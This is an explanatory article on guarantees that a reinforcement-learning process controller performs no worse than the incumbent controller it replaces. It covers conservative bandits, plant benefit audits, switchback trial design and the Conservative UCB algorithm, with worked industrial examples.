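# Guarantees that a learning controller performs no worse than the controller it replaces

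## What does "never worse than the incumbent controller" mean?

Process control is the automatic adjustment of valves, pumps and heaters to keep an industrial plant's temperatures, pressures, levels and product qualities where its operators want them. The controller already running a plant is its *incumbent controller*. Researchers have begun to offer an alternative based on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from the results of earlier actions. Such a *learning controller* chooses actions using a rule that an algorithm changes as data come in. The controller usually has to try an unfamiliar action to find out whether it is better, and some turn out worse, so learning on live equipment can lose a plant money before it gains any. In response, mathematicians and computer scientists have developed *baseline-relative guarantees*, which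 are proofs that performance stays within a stated distance of the incumbent's, with a stated probability. "Never worse than the incumbent" is shorthand for such a proof.

### The control already in place

A distillation column is a tall tower that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) uses the example of a two-product column whose feed holds a light and a heavy component. Most of the light component leaves at the top and most of the heavy one at the bottom. Steam heats the base of the tower. Too little steam leaves light component in the bottom product, and too much wastes fuel.

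*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes plant control as layers working at different speeds. The lowest layer consists of feedback loops, typically PID controllers (named for the proportional, integral and derivative terms in their formula). A loop measures a quantity such as the liquid level in the column, compares it with a target called the setpoint, and moves a valve within seconds to close the gap. Model predictive control (MPC) is often the next layer up. It uses a model of the column to predict the response to a series of moves, solves for the best series, carries out the first move, then measures and solves again. Above MPC, an optimiser may recompute the most profitable setpoints every few hours or days.

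Operators handle what these layers don't. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company that makes synthetic rubber, runs a tower that purifies butadiene. In 2022 its operators were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the tower level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, ENEOS's partner in the project. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the tower's product met specification most of the time, but that how well the valves were adjusted depended on the operator.

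The incumbent on that tower was a set of control loops plus several operators of differing skill. The guarantees require a simpler stand-in for the incumbent, called a *baseline policy*, which is a mathematical rule that gives an action, or action probabilities, for each condition of the plant. Somebody has to decide which operator, or which average of operators, that rule represents.

### Training on records, then tuning on the plant

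A plant's historian, the database that stores time-stamped measurements, setpoints and valve positions, may hold years of the incumbent controller's decisions and their results. Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on such records alone. But Park, Shim and Lee point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes* that chemical plants normally operate within a narrow range of desired conditions. The data therefore contain little about other conditions. Himmel and colleagues add that old records stop matching the plant as equipment fouls and ages and as engineers modify it.

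This is why further tuning after installation is appealing. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Bioprocess Optimization with Historical Data*, Wang, Kontoravdi and Del Rio Chanona use a simulated reactor to train a policy on past batches and then fine-tune it online. At each decision they add a small random disturbance to the policy's chosen action, record what happens, and update the controller on a mixture of old and new data. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a pH controller used on real open photobioreactors. Its designers trained it on the behaviour of an ordinary PID controller and then fine-tuned it daily in operation.

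Random disturbances reduce performance by design, because they push the controller away from the action it rates best. Park and colleagues warn that in a chemical process a single wrong action can bring significant economic loss or physical damage. The updates can also do harm. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), a controller for a simulated hopping robot got drastically worse when fine-tuning began, recovered, and finished above its starting level after a million steps. In 24 runs on simulated benchmarks reported in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the median run needed 12,000 online steps to regain its earlier performance, and all had regained it within 38,000. The usual explanation, which *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot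 Control* (2025) repeats, is that the data a controller collects itself differ from the data it trained on.

Benchmark steps convert only roughly into plant time. At one decision every three minutes, 12,000 steps would take 25 days, rising to 125 days at one decision every 15 minutes, the interval at which the ENEOS operators moved their valves.

A company can avoid tuning on the live plant. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa trained their controller on a simulator built from plant data. Before it got direct control, operators spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. This approach depends on how closely the simulator matches the plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a controller that learned in simulation and then ran the real heating network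 of a research factory in Darmstadt. It operated stably but performed significantly worse than it had in simulation.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

The *state* is the condition of the plant when the controller makes a decision. For the column, it consists of the temperatures, pressure, levels and feed. An *action* is something the controller can do, such as opening the steam valve by two per cent. The *reward* is a number that scores the result of each step, such as the value of the product minus the cost of the steam. Bloor and colleagues, like most control engineers, minimise a cost instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

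Adding up the rewards over time gives the *return*. Because feed quality and weather vary, the same policy earns different returns on different occasions, and the *expected return* is the average over that variation:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A small difference in γ can matter a great deal. The Darmstadt controller decides every three minutes, or 480 times a day. With γ = 0.99, a reward one day ahead gets a weight of 0.99 to the power 480, which is less than one per cent. With γ = 0.999, the weight is 62 per cent. Lademann and colleagues want the objective to capture at least the daily cycle of electricity prices, which it would barely do with γ = 0.99.

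A *bandit* problem has no state. The learner picks one of several actions, collects a reward, and faces the same choice again. Choosing among five steam settings comes close to a bandit problem if the column settles completely between trials. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the action also affects the state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Bloor and colleagues illustrate this with a small reactor model in which strong cooling at medium temperature has a 90 per cent chance of leading to low temperature and a 10 per cent chance of leaving the temperature unchanged. A column whose steam setting today affects its level tomorrow is an MDP.

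Theorists usually score a learning algorithm by its *regret*, the reward lost by not having used the best available policy from the start. An algorithm can have low regret over five years and still perform terribly in its first month, so a plant's operators might also want a guarantee that it will do no worse than the incumbent controller.

### Four choices behind the phrase

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give one exact version. Their learner has a default action, the incumbent's, with expected reward $\mu_0$ per round. If $I_s$ is the action it picks in round $s$, they require

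$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0\qquad\text{for every round } t$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. At every moment, the learner's choices so far must be worth at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have brought in. The formula fixes four things that the phrase "never worse" leaves open.

The μ's are expected rewards, so a learner that chooses well still meets the guarantee if a week of poor feed lowers its realised reward. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considered a condition on realised reward but rejected it as impossible to meet, because even the best policy would sometimes violate it through bad luck. Allowing for luck requires slack that grows with the square root of elapsed time. Plant accounts, however, record realised money, and plants have their own procedures for deciding how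 much of it to credit to a controller. The formula also assumes a single reward. Lademann and colleagues evaluate their heating network on operating cost, security of supply, energy efficiency, wear and carbon dioxide emissions, and a controller can beat the incumbent on cost while wearing out the equipment.

The period over which performance is compared matters just as much. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 per shift in expectation, and a learning controller earns 105 in nine shifts and 70 in one. Over ten shifts, the learning controller is ahead, 1,015 to 1,000. It fails a shift-by-shift test with a 10% tolerance, since 70 is below 90. If the same tolerance is applied to the running total, it fails if the bad shift comes first and passes if the bad shift comes last. A guarantee about the final policy would not cover any of the ten shifts, because it applies only to the controller produced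 at the end of learning. Wu and colleagues chose the running total because the fictional company in their paper needs cash at all times and can't wait for the long run.

The tolerance α, or *conservative level*, is the fraction of the default action's reward that the learner is allowed to lose. Read literally, "never worse" means α = 0, which in the bandit setting rules out learning by experiment. Wu and colleagues' algorithm limits its experiments to a loss budget, the amount by which the total reward so far exceeds the required floor. Each round of the default action adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to this budget. With α = 0 the default action adds nothing, so a learner that starts out knowing nothing about the alternatives can never try one. Any useful guarantee of this type therefore permits some loss, and the amount of money at risk depends on how the reward is defined. If a column turns feed and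 energy costing $95,000 a day into product worth $100,000, a five per cent tolerance permits a daily loss of $5,000, the entire margin, when the reward is revenue, but only $250 when the reward is the margin.

The last part of the guarantee is the *failure probability* δ, which in Wu and colleagues' version covers the whole run. With δ = 0.05, the inequality has at least a 95 per cent chance of holding in every round. δ does not limit the size of the shortfall when the inequality fails. A company with twenty such controllers on independent columns would face up to a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them violates the inequality at some point. These probabilities are guaranteed only if the proof's assumptions hold. One assumption is that the average reward of each action stays constant, which is not true when a heat exchanger is fouling.

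There are three main families of guarantee. Conservative bandits follow the formula above. Conservative exploration, which Garcelon and colleagues introduced, extends the idea to MDPs. Safe policy improvement computes a new policy from logged data and certifies it before it runs. Garcelon and colleagues describe its guarantee as performance at least as good as the baseline's, with high probability.

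| | Conservative bandits | Conservative exploration | Safe policy improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Expected reward of the chosen actions against the default action's | Expected reward of the policies run so far against the baseline's from the same starting state | Expected return of the new policy against the baseline's |
| Window | Running total, at every round | Running total, at every step or episode | The final policy only |
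| Tolerance | A fraction α of the baseline's reward | A fraction α of the baseline's reward | None in the plain form |
| Failure probability | δ, over the whole run | δ, over the whole run | δ, over the chance make-up of the logged data |

A certificate from safe policy improvement applies only to the policy that the engineers installed. If an algorithm keeps adjusting that policy after installation, the certificate no longer applies, and the engineers need one of the other two guarantees.

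### A performance guarantee is not a safety limit

All three families constrain reward, not pressure. For example, the incumbent might earn 100 per hour, while the learning controller earns 104 in 997 hours out of 1,000. In the other three hours, the learning controller drives the column above its pressure limit and earns −200 per hour, penalties included. It still averages about 103, so it beats the incumbent even with no tolerance allowed, despite breaking the pressure limit three times. Enough good hours can outweigh any finite penalty.

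Bloor and colleagues call a limit that holds only in expectation *statistical safety* and a limit that holds at every time step *hard safety*. They write that process plants typically need hard safety both during and after learning, but that standard methods for reinforcement learning with constraints mostly provide statistical safety for the finished policy. Even a small failure probability per step falls short of hard safety. At 480 decisions a day, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach at each decision allows a breach about every two days on average.

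Plants enforce such limits with separate equipment. On the ENEOS tower, fixed rules bounded the learning controller's outputs, and the existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block an action or shut equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit) stayed active. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS told a Yokogawa conference. Safety equipment is still necessary when a controller arrives fully trained and its owners only plan to fine-tune it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that once a policy starts collecting new data, the system is an online control system and has to meet the safety requirements of one.

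These protections have the opposite weakness, since they can miss poor performance within the permitted limits. In the Darmstadt heating network, the old rule-based controller takes over whenever the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves its permitted range, 45 to 85 °C in production mode, and hands control back when the temperature returns to that range. A learning controller could spend months holding the tank at 70 °C and burning more gas than the old rules would have needed, without triggering a takeover.

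## How do plants decide whether a new controller is better?

Plants were comparing controllers long before learning controllers were proposed. Most of the practice developed around *advanced process control* (APC), the industry's name for the control layers above the basic feedback loops, which in most plants means MPC. An APC project can cost from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so managers usually want a forecast of the benefit beforehand, and some want a check afterwards. The forecast combines historian data with assumptions about the unbuilt controller. The check may be an audit of the accounts or a trial in which the running plant alternates between the two controllers.

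### Pricing a controller before it exists

Suppose a buyer accepts ethanol that is at least 74 per cent pure by weight. If the purity fluctuates, operators aim well above 74 per cent so that the dips stay acceptable. The plant then gives away extra purity that nobody pays for, which engineers call *quality giveaway*. Steadier control lets operators move the average closer to the limit. Russell Rhinehart, in Control Global's *Justify improved control via process economics* (2025), applies the same reasoning to the pressure in a distillation column. The lowest pressure in the swing determines how much vapour the column can carry before it floods, and in his illustration steadier pressure permits about 25 per cent more vapour.

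Muske and Finegan set out and test the standard method for estimating a new controller's economic benefit in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*. Engineers choose a base period of normal operation under the incumbent controller and compute the mean and standard deviation of the quantity that matters. They assume that the new controller will reduce the standard deviation by some fraction, then work out how far the mean can move towards the limit. They use a process model to convert that move into changes in material and energy, and prices to convert those changes into money.

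Engineers have three published rules for working out the move. All of them count the gap between mean and limit in standard deviations. For a minimum limit $L$, a mean $\bar x$ and a standard deviation $s$, the count is

$$k=\frac{\bar x-L}{s}$$

If the readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 5 per cent of them fall below the limit when $k=1.645$ and 1 per cent when $k=2.33$. B stands for the base period and C for the new controller.

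*Equal operation at the limit* allows the new controller to break the limit as often as the old one did. This means $k_C=k_B$, which rearranges to

$$\bar x_C=L+\frac{s_C}{s_B}\,(\bar x_B-L)$$

If the spread halves, so does the gap.

*Final fractional violation* disregards how often the old controller broke the limit. The engineer picks an acceptable share $f$, looks up the matching $k_f$, and sets

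$$\bar x_C=L+k_f\,s_C$$

*Equal fractional violation* is a rule for plants that already break the limit often. The engineer replaces $L$ with a substitute limit $L'=\bar x_B-k_f s_B$, which the base data would break a share $f$ of the time, usually 5 per cent. Allowing the new controller the same share gives

$$\bar x_C=L'+k_f\,s_C=\bar x_B-k_f\,(s_B-s_C)$$

Muske and Finegan tried all three rules on a twenty-tray column that concentrates ethanol, with a minimum purity of 74 per cent. During a base period of 240 minutes, operators adjusted the ratio of product to feed by hand, and purity averaged 79.82 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.495. Under automatic purity control, over 90 minutes, it averaged 74.54 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.263. Muske and Finegan put the measured standard deviation of 0.263 into each rule and compared the average purity it predicted with the 74.54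 per cent that the column reached.

| Rule | Calculation | Published prediction (wt%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal operation at the limit | 74 + (0.263 / 2.495) × 5.82 | 74.62 | +0.08 |
| Final fractional violation, 5% | 74 + 1.645 × 0.263 | 74.43 | −0.11 |
| Equal fractional violation, 5% | 79.82 − 1.645 × 2.232 | 76.15 | +1.61 |

(The rounded inputs give 74.61 for equal operation at the limit. The published 74.62 probably comes from unrounded data.)

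If a plant sold this product by weight at a fixed price, such a move could raise its revenue, because 100 tonnes of ethanol makes 125 tonnes of product at the old average purity and 134 tonnes at the new one.

Equal fractional violation is far off because its formula leaves out the real limit. In the ethanol case, it replaced the limit of 74 with 75.72 and measured the column's safety margin from that false limit. Choosing a smaller $f$, to allow fewer violations, makes the target riskier. An engineer who tolerates only one violation in a thousand would use $k_f=3.09$, and the rule would then recommend an average purity of 72.9 per cent, which is below the specification. Muske and Finegan advise against the rule altogether, because frequent violations don't justify an invented limit. They argue that if a plant breaks its limit too often, either the limit isn't the true one and engineers should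 find a realistic value, or the existing control is poor.

The two better predictions are also open to doubt. The base readings had two peaks, which can happen when operators spend part of the time at one setting and part at another. The standard deviation then mostly measures the distance between the settings. A normal curve fitted to those readings puts 1 per cent of them below 74, but 4.2 per cent fell below it. Equal operation at the limit works for non-normal distributions only if both controllers produce the same shape, and here the readings under automatic control had a single peak with a long lower tail. Muske and Finegan attribute the rule's success to the way the two distributions happened to interact. They prefer final fractional violation, which needs an assumption only about the new controller's distribution. The small spread under the new controller also helped, because misjudging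 the gap by a whole standard deviation would have shifted the answer by only 0.26 points.

Fat-tailed data, in which extreme readings are more common than a normal curve predicts, cause the most trouble when violations have to be rare. With a limit at 1.645 standard deviations, a common fat-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation) puts 3.3 per cent of readings beyond the limit, fewer than the normal curve's 5 per cent. With a limit at three standard deviations, it puts 0.69 per cent beyond, compared with the normal curve's 0.13 per cent. A plant that has promised almost no off-specification readings would therefore have five times as many as the normal curve forecasts, although a plant that can tolerate a few may not notice.

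I would worry more about the assumed reduction in spread.

 

Muske and Finegan measured the new controller's spread, but an engineer writing a proposal has to guess it. They report that a typical guess is a 50 per cent reduction, which some practitioners apply to the standard deviation and others to the variance (its square). For the ethanol column, with equal operation at the limit, halving the standard deviation gives a move of 2.9 points and halving the variance gives 1.7. The actual move was 5.3 points, because the standard deviation fell by almost 90 per cent.

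Engineers can also apply the method to an APC system that is already running. Xu, Huang and Tamayo did this in *Assessment of Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control through Variance/Constraint Tuning*, using 26.5 hours of data from an MPC on a refinery unit that removes sulphur and nitrogen from gas oil. They calculated that moving the averages without changing the variability would capture only 6.7 per cent of the gain available to an ideal plant with no variability. This suggests the controller was already doing well given its variability, though a base period of about a day covers little of a refinery's normal range of conditions.

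The forecast benefits tend to be small in percentage terms. In *Benefits from process control*, Marlin, Perkins and colleagues (1991) describe a method for estimating benefits, which more than 40 professionals developed in Australia. The benefits identified in its seven case studies were worth 1.4 to 6 per cent of operating costs. A live trial therefore has to detect a difference of a few per cent.

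### Audits, and how benefits fade

After a project, an auditor can repeat the accounting with real data instead of the assumed spread. In *Capturing and Sustaining the Benefits of Advanced Process Control*, Trivella, Oglesby and Nogueira (2005) report audits at the Sines refinery in Portugal. The audits used six months without APC as the base case. The forecast for the crude distillation unit was a 2.4 per cent increase in feed, and the audit found an increase of more than 4 per cent. Two of the three authors worked for AspenTech, which supplied the controller. Crude quality or production targets can also easily change from one half-year to the next.

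In a more direct test, the refinery's operators also switched the controller off and pushed the feed as high as they could for 24 hours. When they switched it back on, the feed rose by 4 per cent. This test removes most of the seasonal differences, but it is a single comparison, and the operators knew which controller was being tested.

A base period also becomes outdated as operating conditions change. *Analysis of Advanced Process Control Technology and Economic Assessment Improvement* (Asawachatroj and Banjerdpongchai, 2012) draws several recommendations from Bauer and Craig's 2008 survey of economic assessment methods, which included a formal framework for applying them. These include monitoring the benefit continuously, using earlier audits to estimate new projects, and calculating how the plant would perform without APC under *current* operating conditions. Managers need that last estimate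 for comparison, but it has to be calculated because the plant is running with APC and its historian has no record of current performance without it.

Many companies track an easier measure, time in service, which is the share of hours the controller is switched on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites averages of 86 per cent in a Shell survey and 77 per cent in a study of ethylene plants. Time in service can stay high while the benefit disappears. At Sines, the crude unit's controller was on more than 99 per cent of the time, but over three years operators narrowed the limits on the valves and setpoints it could move. Its available degrees of freedom fell from 80 per cent to about 33 per cent. Trivella and colleagues found that the unit's operating point and the tower's performance had changed, and that new operators trusted the controller less.

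Other evidence also suggests that the benefits fade, but it is weaker. According to the Oil & Gas Journal article, APC commonly delivers only half its original value within three years. Its author, then chief technical officer of the monitoring software vendor Matrikon, gives no data for his estimate that 65 per cent of controllers fail within about three years. *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, an Oklahoma State University dissertation, cites reported APC lifespans of 18 to 48 months on process units that last 20 to 30 years. Hawkins and Hackney (2012), of the chemical company LyondellBasell, wrote in *Advanced Process Control* that plants often ran projects without a formal economic analysis because everyone accepted the benefits, and that companies had begun to question those benefits again.

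The strength of any "never worse than the incumbent" claim depends on the incumbent's condition. An MPC that has lost half its benefit is much easier to outperform than the same MPC in its first year, so a learning controller may beat it only because the MPC was poorly maintained.

### Taking turns on the live plant

The most popular live test compares the plant's performance before and after the new controller is installed. Hulbert (2002), who worked at Mintek, a South African minerals research organisation that installs controllers on ore-grinding mills, warns in *Evaluation of the Economic Benefits of Milling Circuit Control* that the results are usually very misleading. Between the two measurements, the ore gets harder, mill linings wear down, or someone recalibrates an instrument. Often the installation team also finds and repairs a fault, and management understandably refuses to reintroduce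 it for the comparison. Craig and Koch (2001), in *Experiment design for the economic performance evaluation of industrial controllers*, use a flotation plant's level control to show that common trial designs can lead to grossly incorrect conclusions.

Hulbert's remedy is to run the incumbent for a period, then the new controller for an equal period, and to repeat this at least four times and ideally many more. The analyst takes the difference between the two periods in each pair and applies a t-test to these differences. Slow changes in the ore largely cancel because they affect both periods in a pair almost equally. Napier-Munn (2008), in *Practical problems in running statistically valid plant trials, and their solution*, reviews statistical methods for salvaging poorly designed trials, such as regression with a variable marking when the new condition was on. He rates none of them as highly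 as a formal paired trial.

Strict alternation can still coincide with a cycle in the plant's operation. If the controllers switch every 12 hours, one of them might get every night shift. A *randomised block* design avoids this. Engineers divide the calendar into blocks within which conditions stay similar, then run every controller once in each block, in random order.

Switching between controllers causes *carry-over*, meaning that each controller takes over the plant in the state the other left it. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyses systems in which the influence of past actions fades exponentially. If the analyst ignores carry-over, the error of a standard on/off trial shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error takes at least eight times as long, compared with four times without carry-over. Discarding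 the data from a *burn-in* period after each switch recovers almost all of the lost speed.

To see the size of the bias, suppose the new controller's whole advantage builds up through the plant's inventory with a time constant of 12 hours, and fades at the same rate after a switch. A trial with daily switching would show only 24 per cent of the true advantage. Weekly switching would show 86 per cent, or more than 99 per cent if the first two days of each week were discarded. Hulbert suggests periods of one day for ball mills, two or three days for mills in which large rocks do the grinding, and a week if the trial includes the process downstream. None of these schedules works for effects that accumulate. If one controller slowly ruins a catalyst, for example, the damage worsens the results of both, and Hu and Wager's assumptions exclude such cases.

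People can bias even a well-designed trial. Hulbert describes staff who wait for the plant to run well before starting a test period, or who delete "abnormal" data afterwards. He also points out that a new controller can reveal how badly the old one was tuned. If engineers then retune the old controller, the trial no longer compares the new one with what the plant had been running. Before the trial begins, its designers need to decide and write down whether the baseline is the old controller as it ran or after retuning, along with the rules for discarding data.

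*Performance Assessments of an Advanced Control System* (Costa, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such choices can matter. The team, which included staff from the mine and the vendor, Andritz, switched an APC system on and off in alternate weeks for 67 days at an iron ore grinding circuit in Brazil. They excluded 13 days, mainly for maintenance and out-of-specification ore. Average throughput was 541.2 tonnes an hour with APC off and 553.7 with it on, a gain of 2.3 per cent. They divided the 28 "on" days according to how often a high level in one tank had restricted the controller. The gain was 5.6 per cent on the nine days with little restriction and 0.7 per cent on the other 19.

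The abstract of the journal version, which Costa and colleagues published in November 2025, leads with the nine-day result, labelled as the unconstrained case. But the analysts compared only the unconstrained "on" days with all the "off" days. They also chose the split after seeing the data, using a restriction that operates only when the APC is on. The 2.3 per cent figure is the fairer estimate of what the mine got. Product size also varied 8 per cent more with the APC on, and weighing one quantity against another is a separate problem.

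### How many days does a trial need?

Costa and colleagues collected more than 19 million records, sampled every 20 seconds. They compared throughput with a Mann-Whitney test, which assumes independent observations. Readings taken 20 seconds apart on a grinding circuit are nearly identical, so the number of records is a very poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

A standard correction exists for data in which each reading has correlation φ with the one before, φ² with the one before that, and so on. Adding up those correlations multiplies the variance of the average by about $(1+\varphi)/(1-\varphi)$. The *effective sample size*, meaning the number of independent readings that would give an equally precise average, is therefore

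$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}$$

One-minute samples give 1,440 readings a day. If the correlation between consecutive readings, φ, is 0.99, they are equivalent to 1,440 × 0.01 / 1.99, or about 7 independent readings. Treating all 1,440 as independent understates the uncertainty by a factor of 14. Faster sampling doesn't help, because readings taken closer together are more strongly correlated. For the same process, 4,320 readings at 20-second intervals are still equivalent to about 7 independent readings, and so are 24 hourly readings.

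Even a correct count of readings can make a trial look more conclusive than it is, because the controller changes only at the switches. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that on/off trials in general can produce many observations from relatively few independent assignments. If engineers randomly choose which controller runs first in each of five pairs of weeks, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible schedules. If the new controller makes no difference, the chance that the actual schedule gives the most favourable result is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. With four pairs, Hulbert's minimum, the chance is 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent, so a test that relies only on the random order can never reach the usual 5 per cent standard. A t-test can, but only by assuming that the differences within pairs follow a normal distribution.

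If a new controller is cheaper to maintain or likely to improve later, managers may only need evidence that it is not appreciably worse than the old one. They can get this from a *non-inferiority test*. Before the trial, the plant fixes a *non-inferiority margin* $M$, the largest shortfall it will tolerate. The new controller passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for its advantage lies above $-M$. Failing to find a difference doesn't count as a pass, because a short, noisy trial could miss even a large one.

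Suppose the margin is 1 per cent of daily profit, daily results have a standard deviation of 3 per cent, and the two controllers are in truth equally good. The plant accepts a 5 per cent chance of passing a controller whose true shortfall equals the margin, and wants an 80 per cent chance of passing an equal one. These two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors. If the days are independent and unpaired, each controller needs

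$$n=\frac{2\,(1.645+0.842)^2\,3^2}{1^2}\approx 112\text{ days}$$

or 224 days in total. If pairing reduces the standard deviation of the differences to 2 per cent, the requirement becomes

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,2^2}{1^2}\approx 25\text{ pairs}$$

or 50 days. The saving depends on how alike the days in a pair are. Without any likeness, the differences would have a standard deviation of 4.2 per cent, and getting down to 2 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.78 within pairs. Burn-in eats into the saving as well. Discarding one day after every switch turns 50 days into about 100.

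The unpaired figure is too low for a plant whose feed comes in long campaigns. If one day's result has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 112 days provide only as much information as about 37 independent days, so an unbroken run of each controller would have to last roughly three times as long. The true difference between the controllers affects the length of the trial even more than the noise does. A controller that is truly 1 per cent better is two margins away from failing, so the unpaired trial needs only 28 days on each controller.

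These calculations also assume that the new controller doesn't change during the trial. If a learning algorithm keeps updating it, the trial measures the average performance of all its versions. Freezing the controller avoids this, but the result then covers only the frozen version, as a certificate from logged data does.

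## How does a bandit algorithm limit what it loses to a baseline?

A company that wants to try new settings without risking much money can keep its current settings until it has earned enough to cover the losses that experiments might cause, and then start experimenting. Wu and colleagues turned this idea into two algorithms and proved how much reward each one gives up. In each round of their bandit problem, the learner chooses either a default action, numbered 0, or one of $K$ alternatives. Action $i$ has an average reward $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1, and each reward equals that average plus independent random noise.

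### The loss budget

Written as a formula, the *loss budget* after $t$ rounds is the learner's total expected reward minus the floor of $(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0$:

$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}-(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0$$

The guarantee holds as long as the budget $Z_t$ never falls below zero. Playing action $i$ for one round changes the budget by $\mu_i-(1-\alpha)\mu_0$. Suppose a round is one shift, the incumbent earns 1 per shift and α is 5 per cent. An incumbent shift adds 0.05 to the budget. A shift that earns 0.90 removes 0.05. A shift that earns 0.97 adds 0.02, even though it earns less than the incumbent.

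The learner can't calculate this budget exactly because the average rewards of the alternatives are unknown. Wu and colleagues' two algorithms account for this in different ways.

### BudgetFirst

BudgetFirst runs the default action for a fixed opening period, then switches for good to an ordinary learning algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). Mathematicians have proved a worst-case regret for UCB over a planned run of $n$ rounds, which holds with probability 1 − δ. If that regret is $R$, the opening period $t_0$ has to be long enough that even losing all of $R$ leaves the total above the floor:

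$$t_0\,\mu_0-R\ge(1-\alpha)\,t_0\,\mu_0\qquad\text{or}\qquad t_0\ge\frac{R}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

If $R$ is worth 30 shifts of the incumbent's production, a 5 per cent tolerance means waiting 600 shifts, or 200 days at three shifts a day. $R$ grows roughly as the square root of $n$, so a plant that plans to run the learner four times as long has to wait twice as long before its first experiment.

The plant doesn't use a better setting during the opening period, even if one exists. BudgetFirst's regret is therefore roughly the ordinary regret multiplied by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, a factor of 20 in this example. The period is so long because BudgetFirst builds up enough margin to cover the worst case before it experiments, and most experiments turn out better than that.

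### Conservative UCB

Conservative UCB instead checks before every round whether it can afford the next experiment. It starts by computing an upper limit $\theta_i$ and a lower limit $\lambda_i$ for the average reward of each alternative:

$$\theta_i=\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{\psi(T_i)}{T_i}},\qquad \lambda_i=\max\left\{0,\ \hat\mu_i-\sqrt{\frac{\psi(T_i)}{T_i}}\right\},\qquad \psi(s)=2\log\frac{Ks^3}{\delta}$$

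Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average of the rewards from action $i$ so far, and $T_i$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it. The gap between an action's limits narrows as the algorithm tries that action more often. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action's true average lies within its limits in every round. In the basic version, engineers supply the default action's average $\mu_0$, so both limits for that action equal $\mu_0$.

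The algorithm then finds the action $J_t$ with the highest upper limit, which is the standard UCB choice. This choice is deliberately optimistic, because an action with a high upper limit is either good, so the plant benefits, or poorly known, so trying it is informative.

Next comes the step that ordinary UCB lacks. The algorithm computes a lower limit on what the loss budget would be if it ran $J_t$ now:

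$$\xi_t=\lambda_{J_t}+\sum_{i=0}^{K}T_i\,\lambda_i-(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0$$

If $\xi_t$ is zero or more, the algorithm runs $J_t$. Otherwise it runs the default action, which adds to the budget. The sum is calculated with the current lower limits for all past trials, so a trial that the algorithm had to count as zero when approving it can count for much more once its results are in.

Wu and colleagues also suggest falling back on the action with the highest lower limit instead. If trials have already shown that some alternative is at least as good as the incumbent, this choice refills the budget at least as fast and loses less. They recommend it in practice, although they argue that it improves the result by at most a constant factor.

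### An example in shifts

Suppose again that the incumbent earns 1 per shift, and that engineers want to try one new steam setting. The setting has no record, so its lower limit is 0. After $m$ incumbent shifts, the algorithm may try it if

$$m+0-(1-\alpha)(m+1)\ge 0\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With α = 5 per cent, the first trial comes after 19 incumbent shifts. With α = 2 per cent, it comes after 49.

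The wait depends heavily on the assumed lower limit of 0. If engineers could guarantee that the new setting earns at least 0.8 per shift, the same test would allow a trial after 3 incumbent shifts with a 5 per cent tolerance, or after 9 with a 2 per cent tolerance. A lower limit of 0 can also be too high. If a bad setting could lose its own shift's production and force a shutdown that lost two more shifts' worth, its lower limit would be −2, and a 5 per cent tolerance would require 59 incumbent shifts first. Wu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that no average is negative.

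After the first trial, the algorithm's choices depend on the noise and on how good the setting is. Suppose results vary from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 0.1, δ is 5 per cent, and the trials average 1.00, the same as the incumbent. The interval's half-width is then a tenth of the one in the formula above, which is for a noise level of 1. After one trial the lower limit rises from 0 to 0.76. With α = 5 per cent, the algorithm can run nine trials in a row before it has to go back to the incumbent.

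| | α = 5% | α = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent shifts before the first trial | 19 | 49 |
| Incumbent shifts in total, if trials average 1.00 | 28 | 251 |
| Incumbent shifts in total, if trials average 1.05 | 19 | 49 |

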